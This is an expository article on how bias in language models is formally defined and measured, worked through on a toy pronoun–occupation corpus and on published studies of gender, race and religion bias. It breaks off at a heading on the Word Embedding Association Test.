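# Formal definitions of bias in language models and the word distributions they describe

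## What a language model learns and what "bias" can mean

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next word or a missing one. It learns these probabilities from a large body of text, called its training text. When researchers call a model biased, they usually mean that its probabilities differ between social groups. For example, the model may give "nurse" a higher probability after "she" than after "he", or give words for violence a higher probability near "Muslim" than near the names of other religious groups. *A Survey on Bias in Deep NLP* (Garrido-Muñoz, Montejo-Ráez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, tested 388 occupations and found 83 per cent of them more likely to go with a male word than a female one.

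Turning "leans" into a formula, though, requires choosing a comparison. One researcher compares two groups with each other, another compares the model with employment statistics, and a third compares it with the text it learned from. They can disagree about whether the same model is biased even if none of them has miscounted.

### Probabilities over word sequences

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a model that receives the words "so long and thanks for". The model gives the next word a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the", 0.15 of being "your" and 0.08 of being "that". A list like this, which has a probability for every possible next word and adds up to 1, is a probability distribution.

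Each number in the distribution is a conditional probability. P(w | h), read "the probability of w given h", is the share of the cases of h in which w also occurs. To calculate it from a text, one counts how often w follows h and divides by how often h appears. Jurafsky and Martin do this for 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, California. "I" appears 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so P(want | I) is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. These probabilities reflect different kinds of facts without distinguishing between them. Verbs tend to follow "to" because of English grammar, while "Chinese" is about six times as likely as "English" after "want" (0.0065 against 0.0011) because of what people in Berkeley wanted to eat.

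Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A system that only ever predicts the next word therefore has, implicitly, a probability for every possible text. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, uses this to define the terms. A language is a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, and a language model is a second distribution that someone builds to approximate the first. (Current models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For common English words the difference hardly matters.)

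Masked language models, of which BERT is the best-known family, learn to predict a hidden word from the words before and after it. For "___ is a nurse", such a model gives probabilities for pronouns given a job. A left-to-right model uses only the preceding words, so "She is a ___" gives probabilities for jobs given a pronoun. It can also give probabilities for pronouns given a job if the job comes first, as in the textbook's example "The professor said that", where the next word in the training text is "he".

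To produce text, a program picks a word from the distribution, adds it to the sentence and repeats. It can draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, or it can always take the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding. Lowering a setting called temperature moves random drawing closer to greedy decoding by sharpening the distribution before the draw, and raising it flattens the distribution. In the "so long and thanks for" example, Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The output can therefore be much more lopsided than the model's original probabilities, so anyone measuring bias has to choose between reading the probabilities and counting words in the output.

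### A corpus small enough to count

All the worked calculations use an invented corpus of 1,000 sentences, each with one pronoun and one job, such as "She is a nurse" or "He is a teacher".

| | nurse | doctor | teacher | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 90 | 110 | 200 | 400 |
| he | 10 | 290 | 300 | 600 |
| total | 100 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |

The toy model copies these frequencies exactly. Its learned distribution, meaning the word probabilities it has after training, is simply the table divided through.

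Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each job given the pronoun. Of the 400 "she" sentences, 90 mention a nurse, so P(nurse | she) = 90/400 = 0.225. Dividing each count by its column total gives the probability of the pronoun given the job. Of the 100 nurse sentences, 90 have "she", so P(she | nurse) = 90/100 = 0.9.

| | nurse | doctor | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability of the job, given "she" | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
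| probability of the job, given "he" | 0.017 | 0.483 | 0.5 |
| probability of "she", given the job | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.4 |

The two directions are easy to confuse. Nine in ten of the nurses are "she", but fewer than one in four of the people called "she" are nurses. Both figures come from the same 90 sentences, divided by the 100 nurse sentences in the first case and the 400 "she" sentences in the second. Bayes' rule relates them: P(she | nurse) = P(nurse | she) × P(she) / P(nurse) = 0.225 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 0.9. For "doctor", the probability is 0.275 in both directions, but only because the corpus happens to contain 400 "she" sentences and 400 doctor sentences.

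The word "teacher" has a probability of exactly 0.5 after either pronoun, so knowing the pronoun doesn't help predict whether the person teaches. Given "teacher", however, "she" has a probability of 0.4 and "he" has 0.6. This imbalance has nothing to do with teaching, since the share of "she" in the whole corpus is also 0.4. A researcher who compares the probabilities of jobs across pronouns will find no bias about teachers, while one who expects the two pronouns to be equally likely with every job will find some. The definitions of bias in the literature disagree about this word, and recounting the corpus could not resolve the disagreement.

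### Why training pulls a model towards the counts

The toy model copies its text because its inventor says so. Real models come close to doing so because of what their training rewards. At each position in the text the model receives a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log P(the word that actually came next | the words so far)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual word a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. The average penalty over the whole text is the cross-entropy, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this average.

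On the 400 "she" sentences, a model that gives each job a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.0986 on the job word. A model that matches the corpus frequencies, 0.225 for "nurse", 0.275 for "doctor" and 0.5 for "teacher", has a loss of 1.0372. If the probabilities exaggerate the differences between these frequencies, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the loss rises to 1.1390.

A model that ignored the pronoun and always predicted the overall shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.943 on the job word over all 1,000 sentences, compared with 0.875 for the model that treats "she" and "he" differently. Training on this text therefore favours the model that uses gender, for the same reason that it favours one that has learned grammar.

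Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, prove the general result for an idealised recommendation system, which predicts a customer's next choice much as a language model predicts a word. For a given context, let f(k) be the share of cases in which word k came next, and p(k) the probability the model gives to k. The average loss in that context is −Σ f(k) log p(k), and the p(k) must add up to 1. Minimising the loss under that constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives f(k)/p(k) = λ for every word that occurs. Both f and p add up to 1, so λ = 1 and p(k) = f(k), which means the best possible predictor gives each word a probability equal to the share of cases in which it followed that context.

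Even this predictor has a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. The lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy of the text, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains. For the job word after "she", this is the 1.0372 given above.

### Two ways to measure the gap between distributions

What a model pays above the floor has a name of its own, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same words it is

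KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

and it equals zero only when the two are identical. With the corpus frequencies after "she" as P and the know-nothing model as Q, it comes to 1.0986 − 1.0372 = 0.0614. Since the entropy of the text is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy and lowering the KL divergence from the text to the model are one and the same thing. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the consequence that a model's output probabilities reflect the empirical frequencies in its training data. Resnik adds a practical point. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so developers cannot compute the divergence from it, and they use cross-entropy on a very large sample of text as a stand-in.

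KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q, unlike an everyday distance. Swapping them in the example changes it from 0.0614 to 0.0600. It is also infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P gives any probability above zero.

The other common measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and the order of the two distributions doesn't matter. It is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the know-nothing model after "she", it is ½ × (0.108 + 0.058 + 0.167), or 0.167.

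A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. A model could copy the corpus except that it never predicts "nurse" after "he" and adds that probability to "doctor" instead. Its total variation distance from the corpus would be only 0.017, but the KL divergence from the corpus would be infinite because the model gives zero probability to a word that appears in ten of the corpus's sentences. A small KL divergence does guarantee a small total variation distance, because by Pinsker's inequality total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. In the earlier example, total variation is 0.167 and this upper limit is 0.175.

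### How closely real models copy

The proof by Han and colleagues assumes that the model has a separate, freely adjustable distribution for every context, which no real model has. Most long contexts occur once or never, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to supply counts for entire sentences. A neural network therefore has to apply what it learns from one context to similar ones.

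There are still good reasons to expect close copying. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) study recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers in most current systems. They prove that minimising next-word loss yields, with high probability, a model whose output is nearly indistinguishable from the training distribution to any checker of limited size that looks at a fixed number of consecutive tokens. The resemblance therefore covers stretches of text as well as single words. It has limits, which they illustrate with a prompt that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The prompt determines the correct continuation, but for large enough numbers the model would have to solve a factoring problem that is probably beyond it.

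Other departures are more ordinary. In the mathematical model that Han and colleagues analyse, common items are learned faster early in training. Developers tend to stop training once the average loss levels off, which can leave rare items under-learned. The training text is also an unrepresentative sample of human writing. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other rich countries wrote a disproportionate share of it, and filters meant to remove toxic pages often throw out harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. A skew in the model may have entered at any of these points. The toy model has the advantage that all its skew comes from the 1,000 sentences.

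Everything so far concerns the base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, and on rewards for solving problems. Training on instructions still minimises cross-entropy, but on different and much more selective text. Training on preferences and rewards breaks the link to word frequencies, because the model's training score no longer depends on matching how often a word occurs. This also matters for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration, under certain conditions, for models trained with cross-entropy. Its theory gives no reason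 to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but does not rule it out. A bias score for a base model may therefore be a poor guide to the assistant that developers make from it.

### Senses of the word "bias"

In statistics, bias is the systematic error of an estimator, a method that turns a sample into an estimate. It is measured as the difference between the average estimate over many samples and the true value. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, suggests that this usage may have begun with the statistician Ronald Fisher. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) uses a looser definition that counts any gap between a sample and its population as bias. If the people in a sample average 210 cm in height and the population averages 170 cm, the bias is 40 cm, even if the sample was random. Under the stricter definition, the error from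 one unlucky sample isn't bias, because a method is biased only if its errors don't average out to zero over many samples.

The counting behind the toy model is unbiased by the stricter standard. Suppose 90 per cent of the nurse sentences in an endless text have "she". If we repeatedly draw 100 of these sentences at random and take the share with "she", the estimates will average 0.9, which is the true share. An unbiased estimator can therefore reproduce a nine-to-one skew in the text.

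The inductive sense of bias comes from the theory of learning. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) sets out this definition and Mitchell's argument that learning needs bias. The toy corpus contains no surgeons, so the frequency of "she" among surgeons is zero divided by zero, and a learner that sticks strictly to the data cannot make a prediction. To make one, it must assume something, perhaps that surgeons are like doctors, which gives 0.275, or that the pronoun follows its overall share, which gives 0.4. The data are consistent with both assumptions. Nobody proposes to remove this kind of bias, because nothing can be learned without it.

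Some researchers use "bias" for any lopsided frequency, even one that involves no social group. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, call a word biased if the labels that occur with it are distributed very differently from the labels in the data as a whole. Their example is "nobody", in a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled for whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it, or neither. Of the 2,381 training pairs containing "nobody", all but 13 are labelled "contradiction". If the same criterion is applied to the toy corpus, with pronouns in place of labels, "nurse" is biased and "teacher" is not, because the share for "teacher", 0.4, matches the overall share.

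Most people who worry about biased AI have the social sense in mind. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues take their definition from sociology, where bias is a prejudice that people consider unfair, for or against a person, group or thing. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) observes that in everyday speech "bias" can also mean a harmless liking. Critics of AI systems mean something worse. Resnik argues that harmful bias is unavoidable in any large language model of the current kind.

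Unlike the other senses of bias, the social sense depends on a judgement about what is unfair, and people who agree on every number can disagree about that judgement. In *Bias, Fairness, and Privacy*, lecture notes from Columbia University, Deas asks students to imagine dividing $1,000,000 among five cities. Equal shares, shares by population and shares by need could each be called fair, and each makes the other two look skewed. Deas advises anyone who calls a model's behaviour biased to say which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why.

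## Bias as a gap in word probabilities between two groups

In the toy corpus, "nurse" has a probability of 0.225 after "she" and 0.017 after "he". The most direct definition of bias is the difference between these two probabilities. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues build a definition of this kind in four steps, and other researchers have applied the same idea to whole distributions and sentences. Deciding which words to compare, and whether a difference in their probabilities is a fault, is harder than calculating the difference.

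### From scholarships to words

The survey starts from demographic parity, a test of fairness for automated decisions. Suppose a program decides who receives a scholarship. Let Ŷ be 1 if the program grants one, and let A be 0 for men and 1 for women. Demographic parity requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

and the bias is the absolute difference between the two sides. If the program funds 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, the bias is 0.10, whatever their grades. A related test, equal opportunity, compares only the applicants who deserved a scholarship, so it needs a record of who they were. Demographic parity needs only the decisions and the groups, which makes it easier to apply to a language model.

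In the language version, the next word being "nurse" takes the place of the program granting a scholarship, and a gendered word earlier in the sentence takes the place of the applicant's gender. The analogy is imperfect because training text, unlike most scholarship records, has no column for gender, so someone has to list the words that stand for each group. Also, applicants want scholarships, but a higher probability of "nurse" is neither a benefit nor a harm in itself.

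### The four definitions

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues define stereotyping bias (Definition 1) as the "undesired variation of the probability distribution of certain words" depending on the words that came before. They would expect words for professional skills, for example, to be about equally likely after "man" and after "woman". They don't object to every such regularity. It isn't unfair to anyone, for instance, if a model has learned that a car that keeps breaking down is more likely to have an accident.

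Definition 2 describes the stereotype itself, before any words come in. It uses an ontology, which is a formal description of things and the relations between them:

⟨C, P, I, L, pₚ, Pₛ⟩

C is a set of classes, such as Woman, and P is a set of properties, such as works-in and has-job. I contains individuals, and L contains literal values such as "female". In the survey's example, Christine is an individual of the class Woman who works in a hospital and has the job of doctor. The last two entries in the tuple are the protected property pₚ, which is has-gender, and the set of stereotyped properties Pₛ, which contains has-job. The tuple means only that jobs *could* be unevenly distributed between the genders. Finding out whether a given model has such a skew requires measurement.

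Definition 3 adds two lists of words. The protected terms Tₚ express values of the protected property, such as "woman" and "girl" for gender. The stereotyped terms Tₛ express values of the stereotyped properties, such as "doctor" for has-job. Each term must correspond unambiguously to its value.

Definition 4 then gives the measure:

bias = d( P(w₁, …, wₘ | tᵢ), P(w₁, …, wₘ | tⱼ) )

Here tᵢ and tⱼ are protected terms for two different groups, the sequence w₁, …, wₘ contains a stereotyped term, and d is any distance. If d is the absolute difference, the toy model's bias for "nurse" is 0.225 − 0.017 = 0.208. The bias is also 0.208 for "doctor", in the other direction, and zero for "teacher".

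The ontology matters because it includes relations as well as words. In "The nurse treated her", a female word appears near "nurse" but refers to the person being treated. A program that counts nearby words would treat this as evidence of the stereotype, while the has-job relation rules it out. However, Definition 4 uses only sequences of words, so it captures the relation only if the researcher writes test sentences that express it, such as "She works as a nurse".

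### A worked example that measures something else

To illustrate Definition 4, Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues imagine a model trained on two sentences, one in which Christine works as a nurse and one in which a man is the doctor. They give its bias as

|P(works as a nurse | Christine) − P(works as a doctor | Christine)|

and suggest the same calculation for "man" as another valid measure. But this isn't what the definition describes. Definition 4 keeps the sequence fixed and changes the group, while the example keeps the person fixed and changes the job.

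On the toy corpus, the example's formula gives |0.225 − 0.275| = 0.05 for "she" and |0.017 − 0.483| = 0.467 for "he". A model that ignores gender and always predicts the overall shares, 0.1 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "doctor", has zero bias under Definition 4. Under the example's formula, its bias is 0.3 after either pronoun, because the corpus has four times as many doctors as nurses. The survey recommends averaging over many such comparisons, but here the average is 0.258 for the toy model and 0.3 for the model that ignores gender, which would therefore count as more biased.

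Keeping the signs of the two differences and subtracting one from the other repairs the example. The result is (0.225 − 0.275) − (0.017 − 0.483) ≈ 0.417, and zero for the model that ignores gender. This equals the gap for "nurse" plus the gap for "doctor", so the repair leads back to Definition 4.

### Differences and ratios

Leaving d open also means that the measured bias depends on which d is chosen. In the toy model, "nurse" and "doctor" are equally biased by absolute difference, but "nurse" is 13.5 times as likely after "she" as after "he", while "doctor" is only 1.8 times as likely after "he" as after "she". The choice matters even more for rare words. If a model gives "welder" a probability of 0.0001 after "she" and 0.001 after "he", the absolute difference is a negligible 0.0009, but the word is ten times as likely after "he".

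Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues use a measure based on the ratio in *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026). Their tool fills a slot in a prompt with names from two lists and averages the probability of a given next word over each list. It divides one average by the sum of both, so 50 per cent means no gap. In the toy model, the female share would be 93 per cent for "nurse", 36 for "doctor" and 50 for "teacher". They gave Apertus-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the prompt "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a", with 15 female and 15 male names.

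| next word | share for female names | share for male names |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| doctor | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| teacher | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| professional | 31.4% | 68.6% |

The splits for "doctor" and "teacher" are almost equally far from 50 per cent, at 9.3 and 10.2 points respectively, so the numbers alone can't justify describing them differently. Pelossi and colleagues describe the "doctor" split as a moderate skew in a model that treats several major professions relatively fairly, but present the "teacher" split as a sign of systemic bias.

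### Who decides what is undesired

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues let the engineer choose which domains to monitor and which distributions to expect. Definition 1 includes the word "undesired", but under Definition 4 any distance above zero counts as bias, so whoever chooses the terms has to judge what is undesired. If someone listed "actress" as a stereotyped term, they would find a very large gap between "she" and "he", even though the model had only used the word correctly.

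Lists of protected and stereotyped terms are easy to get wrong. The survey gives "nurse" as an example of both, first as a protected term for gender, with "actress", "woman" and "girl", and then as a stereotyped term, with "doctor". It belongs only on the second list. As a protected term, "nurse" would have to mean a woman unambiguously, which is the stereotype that the definition is supposed to detect. It doesn't mean that in the toy corpus either, where ten of the hundred nurses are "he".

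Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, tried using a program to choose the terms instead. The program used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. They ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each word was associated with one group, and asked five people to judge the top 100 words for each group. For Islam, the judges considered 32 per cent of the words severely negative, including "terror" and "terrorism". The list also contained "mosque", "Ramadan" and many ordinary first names, so people still had to judge which associations were harmful.

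A definition of bias can also leave out any judgement about fairness. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, call a model socially biased if its response changes when a person's social group changes and the measurable facts stay the same. They treat whether the change is unfair as a separate question for moral philosophy.

Cook and Kazinnik's experiment shows the advantage of swapping terms. A researcher who studies real lenders has to compare different applicants, who may differ in more than race. With a model, the researcher can submit the same application twice and change one word. If the model runs without randomness, that word must have caused any difference in the answer. Cook and Kazinnik told models to act as a loan officer and described a Black or white man with a credit score between 500 and 850. Mistral v0.3 Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters,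 set higher interest rates for Black applicants with scores below 600, and the gap shrank above 650. Yet when asked whether to approve the loan, the same model was more confident about Black applicants than white ones at low scores. The higher rates, which disadvantage Black applicants, and the greater confidence, which favours them, both count as bias because the definition covers gaps in either direction.

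### Comparing whole distributions

Instead of choosing stereotyped terms, a researcher can compare everything the model might say next. On the toy corpus, the total variation distance between the job distributions after "she" and after "he" is

½ × (|0.225 − 0.017| + |0.275 − 0.483| + |0.5 − 0.5|) = 0.208

This equals the gap for "nurse" because "nurse" is the only word more likely after "she". In general, total variation distance is the largest gap that someone could find by choosing which set of words to measure.

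Liang and colleagues take a context that describes a man and replace the gendered words so that it describes a woman. They call the model locally biased if its next-word distribution changes significantly. They measure the change with KL divergence and the Hellinger distance, which is based on the square roots of the probabilities. For the toy model, the KL divergence is 0.431 from "she" to "he" and 0.229 from "he" to "she". The squared Hellinger distance is 0.074 in either direction.

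Comparing whole distributions counts harmless differences as well as harmful ones. For example, "herself" should be much more likely after "She hurt" than after "He hurt", so a model could get a perfect score of zero only by getting its pronouns wrong.

Liang and colleagues focus on the difficulty of separating stereotypes from ordinary knowledge. In the sentence "The man performing surgery on a patient is a ___", a model may favour "doctor" because of a stereotype about men or because the sentence mentions surgery. A good model should give "doctor" the same high probability for a man and a woman. Liang and colleagues therefore measure both how close the two distributions are and how much probability each gives to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every word the same probability would produce identical distributions for men and women, but would give the actual next word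 very little probability.

"Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models" tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on simple templates and on 16,338 contexts from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken video reviews. To reduce the bias, its method removed information that a classifier could use to identify the group from the model's internal representation of the context, then mixed the resulting prediction with the original one. The unaltered model predicted text best but had the largest gaps, and full removal had the opposite result. Between these extremes, the first improvements in fairness often made the predictions only slightly worse.

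For complete sentences, they measured what they call global bias, using a classifier of "regard", meaning how favourably a text presents a group. On templates about respect, the share of sentences with negative regard differed between male and female prompts by 16 percentage points in the original model and 0.3 points in the altered one. On templates about occupations, this gap fell from 8.4 points to 3.4, while the gap in positive regard grew from 0.4 points to 1.2.

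Human ratings on the religion prompts were less impressive. Five raters scored the fairness of the sentences from 1 to 5, and the average rose only from 3.93 to 4.00. The average difference in fairness between sentences about different religions fell further, from 0.74 to 0.59. The two figures measure different things, because a model that insulted every religion equally would have no gap but a very low average. Every definition based on a gap between groups would miss its insults.

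### Gaps in sentiment

A next-word distribution covers only one step in generating a text. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compare the sentiment of whole continuations. They swap one term in a prompt, generate many continuations of each version and use a classifier to score every continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). This gives a distribution of sentiment scores for each version of the prompt.

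Demographic parity could apply here directly, by calling every score above some threshold τ "positive" and comparing the share of positive texts. But the answer would depend on τ. Huang and colleagues therefore average the gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

W₁ = average over τ of |P(S > τ) − P(S̃ > τ)|

where S is the sentiment score for the original prompt and S̃ the score for the swapped one. This average is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other. A model counts as fair if the distance stays below a chosen limit for every swap.

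Suppose a sentiment classifier scored the toy corpus's nurse sentences 0.5, teacher sentences 0.7 and doctor sentences 0.9. The sentiment distance between "she" and "he" would be 0.083. If the classifier gave all three jobs the same score, that distance would be zero, even though "nurse" would still be 13.5 times as likely after "she".

In the opening example, GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and 1,000 of the same prompt with "an accountant". The texts about bakers were more positive, with a distance of 0.13. The main experiment used two models the researchers trained, one on Wikipedia and one on news. They tested 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, each in ten templates, with 1,000 continuations per prompt. They picked the countries for having especially positive or negative continuations, so the gaps between these countries are weak evidence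 about a typical pair.

They then trained the models further to shrink the gaps, by making either the internal representations of the two prompts more similar or only the sentiment predicted from those representations. To check the result without relying on a classifier, they had people rate 50 sentences per prompt. The distance between "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056 after the sentiment-based training, and the distance between "Libya is" and "Iceland is" fell from 0.291 to 0.155. Samples this small produce some distance by chance. If half the sentences from a single source scored 0 and half scored 1, two samples of 50 would differ by about 0.08 on average. The drop for designers and accountants is too large to be noise, but the remaining 0.056 may be due to chance alone.

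It is less clear who is wronged when a model writes more negative sentences about accountants. Huang and colleagues don't try to settle this. Their method takes as input a list of terms that ought to be treated alike, and they suggest that laws or regulators might supply the list.

### From groups to words, and from words to groups

All the measures so far start with a group and look at what follows. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, separate this from the reverse direction. Their first condition, demographic-invariant generation, requires that

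P(y | g(d)) ≈ P(y | g(d′))

for every output y and all groups d and d′, where g(d) is a prompt that mentions group d. In other words, changing the group in the prompt should leave the distribution of outputs about the same. Their second condition, stereotype-free inference, requires that

P(d | x) ≈ P(d′ | x)

for a prompt x that contains a cue such as "doctor" or "nurse". The model should find each group about equally likely.

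In the toy model, "teacher" satisfies the first condition and fails the second, since it is equally likely after either pronoun but goes with "he" more often. A model that ignored gender altogether would satisfy the first condition for every job and fail the second for every job, because "she" makes up only 40 per cent of the corpus. Within a single table like this one, the second condition is the stricter. If both pronouns have a probability of 0.5 for every job, then knowing the job tells us nothing about the pronoun, and so the pronoun tells us nothing about the job. The reverse holds only if the two pronouns are equally common overall. (A real model answers the two kinds of question from different prompts, and nothing guarantees that its answers fit into one consistent table.)

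To reduce both kinds of bias, Lin and colleagues find the units in the model's last layer that contribute most to the bias and set their values to a constant. They search in two ways, one for each direction. For stereotype-free inference, they used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because ___ did not like the design". Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 chose the stereotyped option 62.6 per cent of the time and the opposite one 37.4 per cent, a gap of 25.3 points. The gap for the smaller Llama-3.2 was 91.4 points. Their better method reduced these gaps to 1.0 and 3.0 points.

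Those are large improvements, but a model can do well on the test without meeting the condition. WinoBias is balanced between the genders, so a model that always answered "he" should agree with the stereotype in about half the sentences. Its gap would be close to zero, even though it would never treat "she" and "he" as equally likely.

The test of demographic-invariant generation has a similar weakness. One of the datasets, StereoSet, offers words such as "soft" and "determined" for the blank in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". On the gender items, Llama-3.1 preferred the stereotyped word 77.3 per cent of the time, and 68.8 per cent after the intervention. But the condition concerns what happens when the group changes, and this item, like the survey's example with Christine, keeps the group the same and changes the word. A model could prefer "soft" because it is the more common word,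 whoever the sentence is about.

### What closing the gap costs

Developers can remove the gaps by changing the training text. In counterfactual data augmentation, they add a copy of each sentence with the group terms swapped. On the toy corpus this gives 2,000 sentences, with 100 nurses, 400 doctors and 500 teachers for each pronoun. A model that copies these frequencies satisfies both of Lin and colleagues' conditions exactly, but it predicts the original text less well because it no longer uses the pronoun to predict the occupation. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models (2026)* reports that both the standard method and a version that takes more account of context make GPT-2's most likely next words more evenly split between male and female terms.

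A model can close the gap by dropping stereotypes, but also by generating text that has little to do with the prompt. When Huang and colleagues pulled the internal representations together too strongly, their model produced almost the same text for a new sheriff as for a new designer, and the text had little to do with either job. The gentler, sentiment-based training also had this effect at its strongest setting, where the share of the news model's continuations that mentioned the occupation in the prompt fell from 9.9 to 2.4 per cent. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, stayed at 17.9 and so would not have revealed the problem. Lin and colleagues likewise note that a model that has lost all ability and answers at random shows minimal bias. On WinoBias, an earlier method reduced Llama-3.2's gap to 0.25 points, but the model then chose a word that was neither of the two options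 13.4 per cent of the time.

For assistants that write long answers, matching next-word distributions is also the wrong target. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, or start with the same words and end up with different advice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore ask for something looser, that an answer's recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone should have about the same distribution when irrelevant group information in the prompt changes. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter to the answer. (They acknowledge that these labels are contestable, and there are cases where groups should be treated differently.)

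The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on conversations that mentioned no people, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful answers. This improved the answers but widened the gaps between groups. The reward model, which scores answers during training, contributed to the wider gaps by giving identical answers higher scores when the prompt described someone as white or male.

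Demir and colleagues then tried several remedies. One penalised differences between the next-word distributions for the two prompts, which is close to using Definition 4 as a training goal. It did well on tests with fixed answer options but much worse on free-form answers, where the model inserted short phrases about the user's race or gender and the two answers gradually diverged. Comparing scores instead of words worked best. For each pair, the researchers rewrote the answers to one prompt to refer to the other group, scored both sets under the same prompt and penalised any difference in the averages. This slowed the growth of the gaps during training but did not stop it.

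Other evidence suggests that word probabilities are a poor guide to what a model does in other tasks. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compared scores based on word probabilities with scores based on whether a model wrongly infers one sentence from another, and found a very low correlation. The inference tests were better at detecting models that were still biased after an attempt to remove the bias, but they were also more sensitive to the exact wording of the test sentences. They also correlated poorly with one another, so they do not provide a settled standard for checking word probabilities.

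## Bias as association between word vectors

Before large language models became the main object of study, many researchers looked for bias in word vectors, the lists of numbers (often about 300 per word) that reflect which words appear together. Developers used these vectors in web search and other programs, so a stereotype in the vectors could affect anything built on them. Most measures of this bias use angles and directions instead of probabilities, but under ideal conditions one of the simplest ranks words in the same order as comparing P(w | she) with P(w | he).

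### From neighbouring words to vectors

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. With one entry for "she" and one for "he", the toy corpus gives (90, 10) for "nurse", (110, 290) for "doctor" and (200, 300) for "teacher". To compare two vectors u and v, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v, the inner product, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0.97 for "doctor" and "teacher" and 0.46 for "doctor" and "nurse". No sentence in the corpus contains both "doctor" and "teacher", but the two words appear with the pronouns in similar proportions. Linguists call this second-order co-occurrence, as opposed to first-order co-occurrence, in which the two words themselves appear together.

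The popular word2vec software learns word vectors with a method called skip-gram with negative sampling, which Levy and Goldberg analyse in detail in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Every word gets two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a neighbour, or context, of other words. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the program creates k fake pairs by drawing the context at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that real pairs have high inner products and fake pairs have low ones. GloVe, the other widely used method, fits its vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts.

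Word vectors can also avoid a problem with counting phrases. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers often omit what readers would assume. Counting only these phrases would therefore suggest that nursing is a male job. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", because "nurse" shares more of its other neighbouring words with female words.

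### The Word Embedding Association Test

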